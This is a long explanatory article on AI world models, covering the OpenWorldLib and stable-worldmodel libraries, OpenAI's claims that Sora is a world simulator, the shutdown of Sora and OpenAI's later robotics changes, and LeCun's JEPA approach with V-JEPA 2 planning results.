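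By default, the model takes 50 steps to turn random noise into a video of 129 frames, each 704 by 1,216 pixels. If the user made two single calls with the same photograph instead, the second video would start in the doorway again, because nothing would carry over from the first.

This pipeline calls only Synthesis, so Reasoning and Representation receive no input. The user could send the last frame to a pipeline for the language model Qwen2.5-Omni, ask whether there is a door on the left, and get a text answer. A VGGT pipeline would return a depth map of the same frame. But the video generator doesn't use the answer or the depth map as input, so its next video could show a blank wall where Qwen2.5-Omni had identified a door.

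### What the team tested

Zeng and colleagues ran their tests mainly on two Nvidia data-centre chips, the A800 with 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 with 141. The table summarises their verdicts.

| Model | Task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game-2 | Navigation video | Fast, but colours shift in long videos |
| Lingbot-World, Hunyuan-GameCraft, YUME-1.5 | Navigation video | High quality |
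| Hunyuan-WorldPlay | Navigation video | Best overall visual quality |
| Wan-IT2V | Interactive video | Handles basic interaction, but physical consistency is weak |
| WoW | Interactive video | Wide range of operations, but much less realistic than Cosmos |
| Cosmos | Interactive video | Better quality and physical realism than WoW |
| VGGT, InfiniteVGGT | 3D scenes | Inconsistent geometry and blurred textures after large camera movements |
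| FlashWorld | 3D scenes | Faster, but has trouble combining stable shapes with sharp detail |

These verdicts are based on example images and verbal judgements. The paper has no table of scores and does not report how many scenes the team tried. The Decoder wrote that Hunyuan-WorldPlay "scored the highest visual quality" and used "benchmarks" in a heading, which makes the comparison sound more systematic than it was.

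Without scores, readers can't tell how far ahead of YUME-1.5 Hunyuan-WorldPlay was, or whether the order would hold for other rooms or for the same room with different random noise. Poorly chosen adapter settings could also make a good model look worse than it is. The images do show that the library can run these models and that the reported faults occur.

The released code includes a more systematic evaluation method, although the paper reports no results from it. The code prompts a multimodal language model to grade navigation videos on five criteria: how well they follow the commands, visual quality, consistency over time, scene consistency and smoothness of motion. Scene consistency comes closest to testing memory. None of the five criteria directly measures whether objects obey physical laws.

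A later comparison supports some of the verdicts. *WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a rival library from November 2026, reports that Matrix-Game 2.0's appearance drifts over long runs. In the cases it examined, Lingbot-World, Hunyuan-GameCraft, YUME-1.5 and Hunyuan-WorldPlay all produced coherent navigation. This comparison was also judged by eye, but two teams noticed the same fault in Matrix-Game 2.0. The model's developer, Skywork, says it runs at 25 frames per second, according to The Decoder's *Matrix-Game 2.0 provides an open-source option to Deepmind's Genie 3*. Skywork added a long-term memory in version 3.0 and had reached version 3.5 by November.

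OpenWorldLib supports two simulated environments for robots. LIBERO tests how a robot handles objects, and the paper's example instruction is to put a white mug on the left plate. AI2-THOR simulates household rooms, and the example task there is to take an egg out of the fridge, throw it in the bin and close the fridge door. The paper doesn't report success rates for either example.

Tian and colleagues ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, once on each of three LIBERO tasks. It finished a task with a single object in 179 steps, but hit the 520-step limit on two tasks with several stages. Three attempts are far too few to measure a success rate, but Tian and colleagues did report the failures. The OpenWorldLib paper has no systematic test of interactive video. *iWorld-Bench* provides one, with six tasks that cover control and memory from the viewpoints of ground vehicles, drones, people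 and robots.

### Whether a collection of models can be a world model

The April definition allows a "model or framework", so a set of connected programs can qualify in principle. The Hunyuan-GameCraft pipeline has a reasonable case when it runs as a stream, because it takes in an image, responds to commands and keeps some information between turns. Whether that counts as *long-term* memory depends on how much it keeps. A VGGT pipeline used alone has a much weaker case, because it reconstructs what is in the images and does not predict the consequences of actions.

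The library as a whole is harder to judge. If a user closes a door in the generated video and later asks the Reasoning module whether it is closed, the module can answer reliably only if it has access to the record of what happened in the video. The repository keeps its memory code for reasoning and for visual synthesis in separate folders, and OpenWorldLib's developers acknowledged in their planning document in May 2026 that the interactions between modules were "not yet seamless enough".

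Tian and colleagues propose a stricter test. Their definition of a generative world model requires one persistent state behind all the predictions:

$$z_t \sim q(z_t | h_t), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1} | z_t, c_t), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} \sim g(\cdot | z_{t+1})$$

The formulas for $z_{t+1}$ and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ are the state transition and observation models again, with $c_t$ as the action. The formula for $z_t$ adds a step that infers the state from the history $h_t$ of observations and actions. The system repeats this step whenever a real observation arrives. Closing the door has to change $z$, and every later prediction has to follow from the changed $z$. A "door closed" log entry would not be enough if the video generator never read it.

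Zeng and colleagues could reply that their definition concerns what a system can do, and that separate modules can do it together if they exchange the right information. This is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it. They report no case in which the modules solve a problem jointly, and they don't compare results with and without Memory.

A lenient reading of "framework" also weakens the exclusion of text-to-video generators. A programmer could write a pipeline that sends a typed instruction to a generator such as Wan, saves the last frame of the clip, and supplies that frame with the next instruction. The pipeline would take in images, respond to the user and keep something between turns, although the generator itself would be unchanged. If this is enough, a short program could make most video generators that accept an image the core of a world model. Otherwise, the definition has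 to state what the memory must contribute to the predictions.

### Language models as a base, and the cost of predicting frames

In the paper's discussion section, the team compares two ways to build a complete world model. Many existing designs predict the next video frame, which the team considers close to how people process dense sensory input. It describes people as "pre-trained" in the physical world, while large language models learn from internet text. Even so, the team expects language models to be the practical base for now, citing Bagel as evidence.

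Bagel is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It can reason about images and generate them, but that does not establish interaction or long-term memory, which the team's definition also requires. The team also expects better training data, produced through methods such as synthetic examples and quality checks, to become more important. OpenDCAI, which publishes the library, specialises in tools for preparing data and training models on it, and OpenWorldLib began as an extension of one of these tools, DataFlow.

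The team considers predicting whole frames much less efficient than predicting tokens, although frames keep more information. With the default settings in its code, a Hunyuan-GameCraft video has 129 frames and contains about 331 million numbers, counting three colour values per pixel, while a reply from the Qwen2.5-Omni pipeline has at most 128 tokens. The generator works on compressed latents, so it does not compute every pixel value separately at each step, but the gap is still very large.

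The team attributes part of the problem to the way computers organise data, which it believes favours tokens, and notes that even models designed to predict frames end up processing them as tokens. It calls for new hardware and perhaps a replacement for the transformer. Video is inefficient to process, but the paper has no measurements showing that chips are the cause. Graphics processors multiply large tables of numbers, whether or not those numbers represent tokens. The network's designers choose to divide frames into tokens, so a different network might remove some of the inefficiency on the same chips.

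### stable-worldmodel, a library for latent world models

In February 2026, two months before OpenWorldLib's paper, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, released the library described in *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026). It supports a different line of research, on latent world models, which predict compressed representations instead of pictures. The library covers data collection, training and testing. The documentation from galilai-group, which hosts the project, includes ready-made training scripts.

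Maes and colleagues had a similar motive, though. They found that two earlier projects had each programmed the same simple environment, two rooms joined by a door, and that their versions differed by 81 deletions, 86 additions and 18 changes. These differences made the projects' results hard to compare. The library from Maes and colleagues has 16 environments and four baseline models.

In this library, the `World` object is the simulated environment, and the world model is a separate program that has to predict it. The library tests a model by having a planner use it to estimate how close different action sequences would come to a goal. In the example code, the planner samples 300 sequences of ten steps, and the agent carries out five steps before the planner starts again. The score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. A generator that accepts only a text prompt can't be tested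 this way because it has no input for the candidate actions.

Maes and colleagues used the library to test DINO-WM, a latent world model, on a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Their reproduction of the model succeeded in 94% of attempts when the starting points and goals came from expert demonstrations, but in only 12% when the goals came from the movements of a random agent. They also changed one feature of the environment at a time while keeping the task the same, which reduced the success rate to between 4% and 20%. The rate was 10% with a different background colour, 18% with a different agent colour, and 4% with a different agent size.

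These figures come from one model and one task, with a limit of 50 steps that the original experiments did not have. They also measure the model and the planner together. Even so, they show that a model can appear to work very well and then fail because the background is a different colour, a weakness that could be easy to miss in sample images.

OpenWorldLib covers far more kinds of model than stable-worldmodel, including generators of realistic video, which stable-worldmodel was not built for. Because its outputs are as varied as videos, text answers and point clouds, they have no common measure of success. stable-worldmodel can use a single measure because everything it tests is meant to help an agent reach a goal.

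### The repository in late 2026

The developers created the OpenWorldLib repository in November 2025 and publish it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. In September 2026, its GitHub page showed 516 commits (saved sets of changes). By then, 865 users had starred the project, up from 652 in April, and 53 had made their own copies of the code. These figures indicate interest but don't measure how many researchers use the library.

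The planning document from May lists several kinds of task as fully integrated. Work on long videos and autonomous driving was in progress, and the developers were adding Matrix-Game 3 and six other methods. They wanted to improve the rendering of VGGT's results and had not started work on running inference across several processors for every pipeline. They also planned to add tools for training models, which would take the library beyond its present role.

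OpenWorldLib now has a larger competitor, WorldFoundry, whose catalogue has 270 model entries and 74 benchmarks. Tian and colleagues call OpenWorldLib the system most closely related to WorldFoundry. Like OpenWorldLib, WorldFoundry lacks general training tools, but it records separately whether a model is merely in the catalogue, whether it runs, and whether its scores are comparable with published ones. OpenWorldLib's README has only a list of representative models. In September, that list still included Sora 2, although developers' access to Sora was due to end that month.

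## The case that video generators are world simulators

Under the April 2026 definition, Sora is at most a part that a world model could use. OpenAI, which built Sora, saw it as an early world simulator. Its February 2024 report makes this claim in the title, but the text is more cautious. The report presents Sora as evidence that scaling up video models could eventually lead to capable simulators, and notes that Sora still had many faults as a simulator in 2024.

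### How Sora turned noise into video

Sora's training began with a network that compressed raw video in both space and time into a latent representation, much as V in the 2018 system compressed single frames.

OpenAI then cut the compressed video into spacetime patches, which serve the same role as tokens in a language model. A photograph counts as a video with one frame, so the same network could learn from photographs and videos. OpenAI didn't publish the sizes, but suppose a compressed video has 16 time steps and a grid of 32 by 32 positions. If each patch covers one time step and a 2 by 2 square of positions, the video has $16 \times 16 \times 16 = 4{,}096$ patches.

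The main network learned by repairing damaged videos. In its simplest form, this kind of training reduces the error

$$\| x - D_\theta(x + \sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma,\ c) \|^2$$

where $x$ stands for the clean patches, $\epsilon$ for random noise, $\sigma$ for the strength of the noise, $c$ for the caption and $D_\theta$ for the network's guess at the clean patches. Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, described the task as predicting the noise in an interview soon after the launch of Sora 2, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. The two descriptions are equivalent, because subtracting the noise from the damaged patches leaves the clean ones.

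The program starts a new video from pure noise, and the network's best prediction at that point is a blurry average of the many videos that would fit the prompt. The program removes a little of the noise, the network predicts again from the slightly clearer patches, and the process repeats until a single video remains. This method is called diffusion, and Sora is a diffusion transformer because its network is a transformer.

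In a transformer, each patch can draw on information from the others. With 4,096 patches there are about 16.8 million pairs, and a video twice as long has four times as many, which is one reason video takes so much computation to generate. Peebles attributes object permanence, the ability to keep an object in existence while it is out of sight, to this exchange of information. If a dog walks behind a sign, the patches for the moment it reappears can draw directly on those from before it vanished. He also argues that generating the whole video at once prevents the gradual loss of quality seen in earlier systems.

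To condition the video generator on text, OpenAI trained a captioning model to write detailed descriptions of all the training videos and used a GPT language model to expand users' short prompts into similarly long captions.

### The abilities and failures OpenAI reported

OpenAI gave Sora no built-in notion of objects or three-dimensional space. It nevertheless reported several abilities that it attributed purely to scale:

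- When the camera moves, people and scenery move consistently through three-dimensional space.
- People, animals and objects often persist while something hides them, or after they leave the frame.
- Some actions have lasting effects, such as the bite marks a man leaves in a burger.
- When the prompt mentions Minecraft, Sora generates footage of the game and controls the player in it.

The report also lists failures. Sora did not model shattering glass accurately, food did not always change when someone ate it, long videos could become incoherent, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an early article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a fault in one of OpenAI's demonstrations, in which pirate ships fight inside a cup. The camera moves until the rim is out of the frame, and the rim then rises out of the waves, which is a failure of the consistency that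 OpenAI reported.

In the Minecraft example, Sora generated both the player's moves and their results in one finished clip, so the user couldn't control the player. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator* overrated the example by taking it to mean that Sora could generate interactive worlds.

As evidence that scale helps, OpenAI showed that videos made from the same prompts and starting noise improved markedly with more training computation. The report has no count of how often objects persisted or physical errors occurred at each stage, so the comparison is better evidence about picture quality than about physics. The Decoder reported that Nvidia's Jim Fan and others suspected Sora had learned partly from footage made with Unreal Engine 5, a game engine that calculates each picture from exact geometry. OpenAI did not comment on its data. If Sora did train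 on such footage, its consistent scenes are weaker evidence of what a network can learn from ordinary video.

### From prediction to simulation

Peebles defends the position by analogy with language models, which he argues can only become good at predicting the next token by developing an internal representation of how the world works. Video should make this easier to see, since it directly records what the world looks like.

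Suppose a ball rolls behind a sofa. To predict when it will come out, a network needs something equivalent to the ball's speed and position while it is hidden. There are too many combinations of balls, sofas and speeds to memorise, so training favours a general rule, which takes up less of the network's capacity. On this argument, as predictions improve, the network's internal rules come closer to the causes of what the camera recorded, so that generating a video amounts to running a simulation.

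Part of the case is that video for training is abundant. Peebles concedes that video contains less "intelligence per bit" than text, but he finds it hard to imagine running out. Even cartoons may help, because their characters still walk through scenes, although a model would learn little about aerodynamics from a flying dragon. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024) points out that video captures physical information that is hard to put into words, and proposes that generators could also serve as planners, agents and simulated environments. The robotics system UniPi, for example, uses a generated video as its plan.

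The argument works only if physical mistakes raise the training error enough for the network to learn to avoid them. Suppose a glass covers 2% of the picture and shatters during a fifth of the clip. The shattering then takes up only 0.4% of the patches, and a network can reduce its error much more by improving the wallpaper. Supporters of scaling reasonably reply that once the wallpaper is nearly perfect, the glass accounts for a larger share of the remaining error. But the argument includes no estimate of how much computation that would take.

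The causes must also have visible effects. A closed box full of books can look identical to an empty one, and footage of the two standing still won't show which is which. Peebles accepts a version of this limit. He expects video to work best for phenomena people can see in the physical world, and less well for subjects such as quantum mechanics.

A further difficulty is that most video shows people or animals doing things, so a generator has to predict both their choices and the consequences. For a game like Minecraft, this can be written as

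$$p(o_{t+1} | h_t) = \sum_a \pi(a | h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a)$$

Here $h_t$ is the prompt and everything shown so far, and $\pi(a | h_t)$ is the probability that the player takes action $a$. The last term is the probability of the next frame given that action, which is what a world model in the older sense predicts. If recorded players dig up a block of earth 70% of the time and walk past it 30% of the time, a good generator should show a hole in about 70% of its clips. Learning both how people play and how the game works may well be the simplest way to get such proportions right in every situation.

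However, training only tests the total on the left. Suppose none of the recorded players ever tried to dig through bedrock, which the game doesn't allow. A generator could predict all the recordings perfectly and still show bedrock breaking when prompted to. More varied recordings would narrow this gap, but good predictions of what people have done do not guarantee good predictions of what would happen if they did something else.

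### Sora 2 and the missed shot

OpenAI's September 2025 announcement, *Sora 2 is here*, compares the first Sora to GPT-1 and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5. Its examples include backflips on a paddleboard, where the board has to float and tip correctly under the athlete's weight. The most interesting example is a missed basketball shot. In earlier video generators, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway, but in Sora 2 it bounces off the backboard. OpenAI considers this essential for a simulator, which must "model failure, not just success".

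Peebles distinguishes the model's mistakes from those of the agent it simulates. In the formula, a missed shot comes from $\pi$, the player's behaviour, while a ball that jumps through the air is an error in the last term, the consequences. A generator that shows a believable miss has at least begun to separate behaviour from consequences.

The way Sora worked may explain why balls used to jump. A caption could include the outcome, and the network generated all the frames together, so the last frames, with the ball in the hoop, could influence the ball's flight. The first Sora could also extend a video backwards, and OpenAI showed three clips with different beginnings and the same ending. A physics engine, by contrast, calculates each moment from the one before. Generating in both directions is useful for editing, but it allows a likely ending to produce an impossible path.

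The rebound is better evidence of physical knowledge than another successful shot would be, but it is still an example, not a measured rate. A thousand clips of a player who misses one free throw in four should contain about 250 misses, and each rebound should follow from the speed and angle of the throw. OpenAI gave no such figures, and Peebles claimed only that the model defers to physics "most of the time".

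OpenAI called Sora 2 "far from perfect" but took it as validation that more training on video would bring models closer to simulating reality. Scale alone doesn't explain the improvement. Peebles told Sequoia Capital that the team had spent a long time on basic research into generative models since the first Sora, though he attributed the more intelligent behaviour of simulated agents mostly to scale. He thought the models needed at least one more leap in quality before scientists could run experiments inside them. He said he wouldn't be surprised if video alone was enough for a general-purpose simulator, although he expected some physical agency to help.

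### Hassabis on Veo

Demis Hassabis reached a similar view. He wrote physics engines for games early in his career and knows how laborious it is to program the behaviour of liquids. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he says he was surprised by clips from Google's Veo model that show clear liquids being squeezed through a hydraulic press. He infers that Veo extracted some underlying structure from its training videos.

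Hassabis calls predicting the next frames coherently "a form of understanding". He compares it to a child's intuitive grasp of physics rather than a doctoral student's ability to explain the equations. Some neuroscience theories hold that an animal must act in the world to perceive it properly. Five or ten years earlier, Hassabis would have expected an AI system to need a robot body, or at least simulated actions, to learn intuitive physics, but he concluded from Veo 3 that passive observation can be enough.

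He also has a general explanation for why this might work. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, he argues that most things in nature, from cells to the orbits of planets, have a stable structure because they evolved and survived over time. A neural network can potentially learn such structure. His favourite precedent is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system that predicts a protein's shape without trying every possibility.

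On the podcast, Hassabis allowed that chaotic systems could be harder to model, because tiny initial differences lead to very different results. Splashing liquids often behave this way, and a generated splash can look natural even if its drops land where real drops would not. His evidence for Veo is its appearance, about eight seconds of video whose faults are hard to spot "at least at a glance". That is impressive for a film, but an engineer designing a hydraulic press would also need the pressures to be right.

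The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabi says world models are making progress* presents Veo 3 as one of the world models he had in mind. On the podcast, Hassabis suggested more cautiously that a next stage might be interactive videos that a person could step into and move around in, and said that with these "we're starting to get towards what I would call a world model". Google's Genie 3 is a system of this kind. Hassabis therefore agrees with OpenAI that a system can learn physics by watching, but his idea of a full world model seems closer to the April team's.

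### The closure of Sora and the turn to robotics

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, the website and developers' access. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, from DeepLearning.AI, puts Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day and reports that daily users fell to less than half their peak of about a million. The Sora team had proposed a new model to generate videos within ChatGPT, but OpenAI rejected it because of the training cost. By then, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on a leaderboard of text-to-video models, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google.

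These reasons are commercial and have nothing to do with whether video generators learn physics. The losses matter to an argument that depends on scale, because someone has to pay for larger models. But the effort continued after OpenAI left, because several competitors already had better generators.

OpenAI also kept the research team. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the team would continue its "world simulation research" to advance robotics. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Redirects Sora's Video Tech Toward World-Simulation for Robotics* reports that the team's leader described the aim as learning "to simulate arbitrary environments at high fidelity". By the end of May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was recruiting for a robotics team that he said had grown out of the world simulation programme, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure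 robots*. The programme's leader, Aditya Ramesh, co-wrote the 2024 report.

The original plan would have tested the position in practice. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, explains that a video model like Sora was supposed to acquire physical intuition. The team would then train robot controllers to reproduce what the model had learned, so the robots would drop things if the model's physics was wrong.

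The plan changed in November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into its main research organisation and its applied robotics and hardware teams into another division. The company told Shao that at the start of the year its researchers had assumed it was best to build on models such as Sora. It said it had since found that it could apply general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, directly to robots.

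In October, Nvidia researchers tested agents on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks in which robots handle objects. The best agent built on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51% for a specialised robot controller. 宋 notes that this result depended on running the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which preserved its context between steps. When the model generated the robot's actions directly, it succeeded 66.3% of the time. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, cautions that success in simulation often fails to carry over to real deployments. He also cites the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake's point that robots in factories collect data about their own sites that general datasets can't reproduce.

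This change is a bigger problem for the position than the app's closure, because OpenAI had expected video models to lead to capable robots and then found a route that bypassed them. Cost may have contributed to the decision, as OpenAI had reportedly lost $10.9 billion in the latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Nvidia's test also compared GPT-6 Astra with specialised controllers, not with one distilled from a video generator. The test shows that a robot can do these tasks without a Sora-type model, but it did not measure how much physics such a model learns.

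## The case for predicting abstract states instead of pixels

When OpenAI presented Sora as an early world simulator in February 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that the approach would fail. Nearly three years later, OpenAI stopped building its robotics work around models like Sora. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* quotes LeCun as saying that modelling the world for action by generating pixels is "wasteful and doomed to failure". Landymore's *OpenAI's Video-Generating AI Is "Doomed to Failure," Says Meta's Top AI Scientist* adds that he objects to using the method to understand how the world works, but not to using it to make videos. He wants a model to predict an abstract description of what will happen, without most of the visual detail.

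### A definition that became narrower

LeCun also published a general definition of a world model in February 2024. The model receives an observation $x_t$, its previous estimate of the state $s_t$, a proposed action $a_t$, and a latent variable $z_t$, which stands for anything else that affects the outcome but that the observation doesn't reveal. It then computes

$$h_t = \text{Enc}(x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(h_t, s_t, a_t, z_t)$$

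For a driver reversing into a parking space, $x_t$ is the view in the mirror, $s_t$ includes the low post the driver noticed on the way in, and $a_t$ is a turn of the wheel. The latent variable $z_t$ could be whether someone in the next car is about to open a door, and each of its values gives a different predicted future.

This wording is broad enough to include some video generators. *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models* (2024) uses a definition with the same four inputs. It treats language models and video generators that predict one element at a time as special cases in which observations replace the state and there is no action or latent variable.

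By April 2026 LeCun's wording was stricter. In slides for a lecture at Brown University, he defined a world model as a causal model that predicts, "in an abstract representation space", the outcome of an intervention on a system. Another slide lists what world models should not be, including world simulators, generative models and video generation systems.

LeCun's spoken explanation that day was simpler. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he described a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. An interactive video generator could arguably do that. Requiring abstraction therefore looks more like advice on building a good world model than part of what the term means, and that advice depends on his argument about pixels.

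### Why LeCun considers pixel prediction wasteful

In *AI for the Real World*, an interview published by an investor in his company, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced upright on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall when the hand lets go, but not which way.

Suppose one pixel will be dark (1) if the pen falls to the left and light (0) if it falls to the right, with equal odds. A network that must give a single value minimizes its average squared error by predicting 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25. More training can't reduce this error, because the input doesn't show which way the pen will fall. Across the whole picture, the prediction with the lowest error is a blurry average of the possible futures. LeCun says he has worked on this problem for at least 15 years and spent the first ten failing at pixel prediction.

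If an encoder describes both outcomes with the same number, 1 for "fallen", the prediction can be exactly right, because the encoder has removed the detail that nobody could foresee.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale when the wind blows through roadside trees. A generator has to give every leaf a position, although no leaf affects whether the car will fit into the parking space. Physicists routinely leave out such detail. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, LeCun cites the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, amount and temperature without tracking individual molecules.

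LeCun accepts that predicting every detail works for text. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. For a colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour value, the number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits. LeCun argues that nobody knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over all possible frames.

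Diffusion models sample one sharp future at a time without writing out that distribution, so a generator can show the pen falling left in one clip and right in the next. LeCun acknowledges this option in his 2026 slides. Blurriness is therefore no longer a good argument against video generators, but they still have to use computation and network capacity to produce convincing leaves.

### How a JEPA learns

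LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. "Embedding" is another word for a learned representation. Training on a video with known actions works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current frame into a representation.
2. A predictor takes this representation and the action, and outputs a predicted representation of the next frame.
3. An encoder turns the actual next frame into a representation.
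4. The loss measures the distance between the predicted and the actual representation, and training adjusts the networks to reduce it.

There is no decoder to turn the prediction back into a picture, so the leaves never enter the loss unless the encoder includes them.

This freedom creates a problem called collapse. The encoder could output zeros for every frame, and the predictor could predict zeros. The loss would be perfect, but the encoder's output would contain no information about the frames.

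V-JEPA 2, the version for video that Meta released in 2025, uses two encoders to prevent this. In its first stage of training it fills in hidden parts of videos, and its loss is

$$\| P_\phi(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - \text{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \|_1$$

Here $x$ is the video with patches removed, $y$ is the full video, and $\Delta$ tells the predictor $P_\phi$ where the missing patches were. The bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. The second encoder's weights $\bar\theta$ are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights $\theta$. The symbol "sg" (stop-gradient) prevents training from directly changing the second encoder to make the targets easier. The method works in practice, although LeCun (2024) conceded in *Objective-Driven AI* that, for this family of methods, "we don't completely understand why it works".

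A newer method adds a penalty instead. It appears in *LeWorldModel* (2026), and *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) writes out the loss as

$$\| P(E(o_t), g(a_t)) - E(o_{t+1}) \|^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

where $g$ encodes the action and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty $R$. The penalty is low when the representations of many different frames together form an even, bell-shaped cloud. It checks this by projecting the cloud onto many lines and testing whether each projection looks like a bell curve. If the encoder gave every frame the same representation, each projection would be a single spike and the penalty would be large.

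### V-JEPA 2 and planning by search

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder with up to a billion parameters, trained on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. The videos included no record of actions, so at this stage the model could not predict the result of an action and did not yet meet LeCun's definition.

The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action was seven numbers describing changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The clips included successful and failed attempts, which were not labeled as such. The team called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

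Its representation of a frame is a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers. That is larger than the frame, which has about 197,000 colour values. The representation is abstract because training rewards the encoder for information it can predict and never for being able to rebuild the picture.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into a goal representation $h_g$. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

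$$\| P(h_t, a_{1:T}) - h_g \|_1$$

which is the distance between the predicted representation after $T$ actions and the goal. (The predictor also receives the arm's current position.) The planner draws many random actions, predicts the result of each, keeps those that end nearest the goal, and draws a new batch around them. After several rounds the arm carries out the first action, the camera takes another picture, and the search begins again.

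In one test of this distance, the correct action was to move the gripper about 10 centimetres sideways. The predicted distance was smallest for a move of about 5 centimetres in the right direction, half as far as necessary. Because the arm plans again after every move, it can correct the shortfall on the next one.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which outputs actions without planning, and with Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, which they adapted to accept actions. The table gives success rates from ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

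| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | not tested | 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | not tested | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
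| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

The comparison between V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos is the most direct test of LeCun's argument, since both models predicted the results of actions for the same kind of planner. Cosmos took four minutes to make 800 predictions and choose an action. V-JEPA 2-AC made 8,000 in 16 seconds, which is 150 times as many per second, and did at least as well on every task.

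But the two models differ in more than what they predict. Cosmos has seven billion parameters, several times as many as V-JEPA 2-AC, so some of the difference in speed comes from its size. Cosmos also works on compressed latents, and the planner compared those latents, rather than finished pictures, with the goal. The experiment therefore compares latents designed for rebuilding a picture with latents that were not. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so a better adaptation might narrow the gap.

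People also gave the robot a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, they divided the work into stages by supplying three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position. The system worked towards these for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. Prediction errors build up over long plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

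LeCun proposes solving this with a hierarchy of models. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans only to reach the airport and catch a flight. A lower level plans how to get a taxi, and the lowest plans how to leave the office. Higher levels predict further ahead because they leave out more detail. V-JEPA 2-AC has only one level, and the photographs supply the goals that higher levels would otherwise set.

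### Newer results and AMI Labs

JEPA research in 2026 has concentrated on making the models simpler and finding out when they work. LeWorldModel learns its encoder and predictor together, without a pretrained encoder, and has only about 15 million parameters according to JEPA Wiki's *World Models and Planning*. *UniJEPA* (2026) compares it with other models:

| Model | Planning success | Settings to tune in the loss |
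|---|---|---|
| UniJEPA | 75.8% | 1 |
| DINO-WM | 74.6% | 3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 71.2% | 6 |
| LeWorldModel | 68.9% | 1 |

LeWorldModel was the fastest planner of the four but succeeded least often. Its other main advantage is its simple training, which matters because JEPAs had been "notoriously fragile", according to French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1*.

Terver and colleagues separately varied the encoder, the predictor, the training objective, the amount of context and the planner. *GURU* (2026) reports that the resulting combination outperformed two strong baselines on simulated and real robot data.

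Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that a world model with the bell-curve penalty recovers the true underlying variables of a system under certain conditions, a result *TECH-EXTRA* dates to 25 May. *GURU* gives these conditions as "stationary additive-noise dynamics", meaning roughly that the rules stay the same over time and chance adds a random amount to each next state. A machine whose parts wear out would violate the first condition. The proof answers the worry that a model trained without pictures might learn something unrelated to the real state, but only for systems of this kind. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described the May papers from LeCun's circle as support for the JEPA target and evidence that current models remain brittle.

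LeCun now pursues this research at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris company founded in December 2025. TechTalks' *What is next for Yann LeCun after his departure from Meta?* (2025) reported that he announced the company when he confirmed he was leaving Meta. By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion. The company aims to build systems that understand physical environments, remember, reason and plan, for uses such as industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. In his slides, LeCun gives jet engines with more than 1,000 sensors as an example of something a JEPA could learn to model. This use suits his approach because modeling sensor readings doesn't require generating realistic images.

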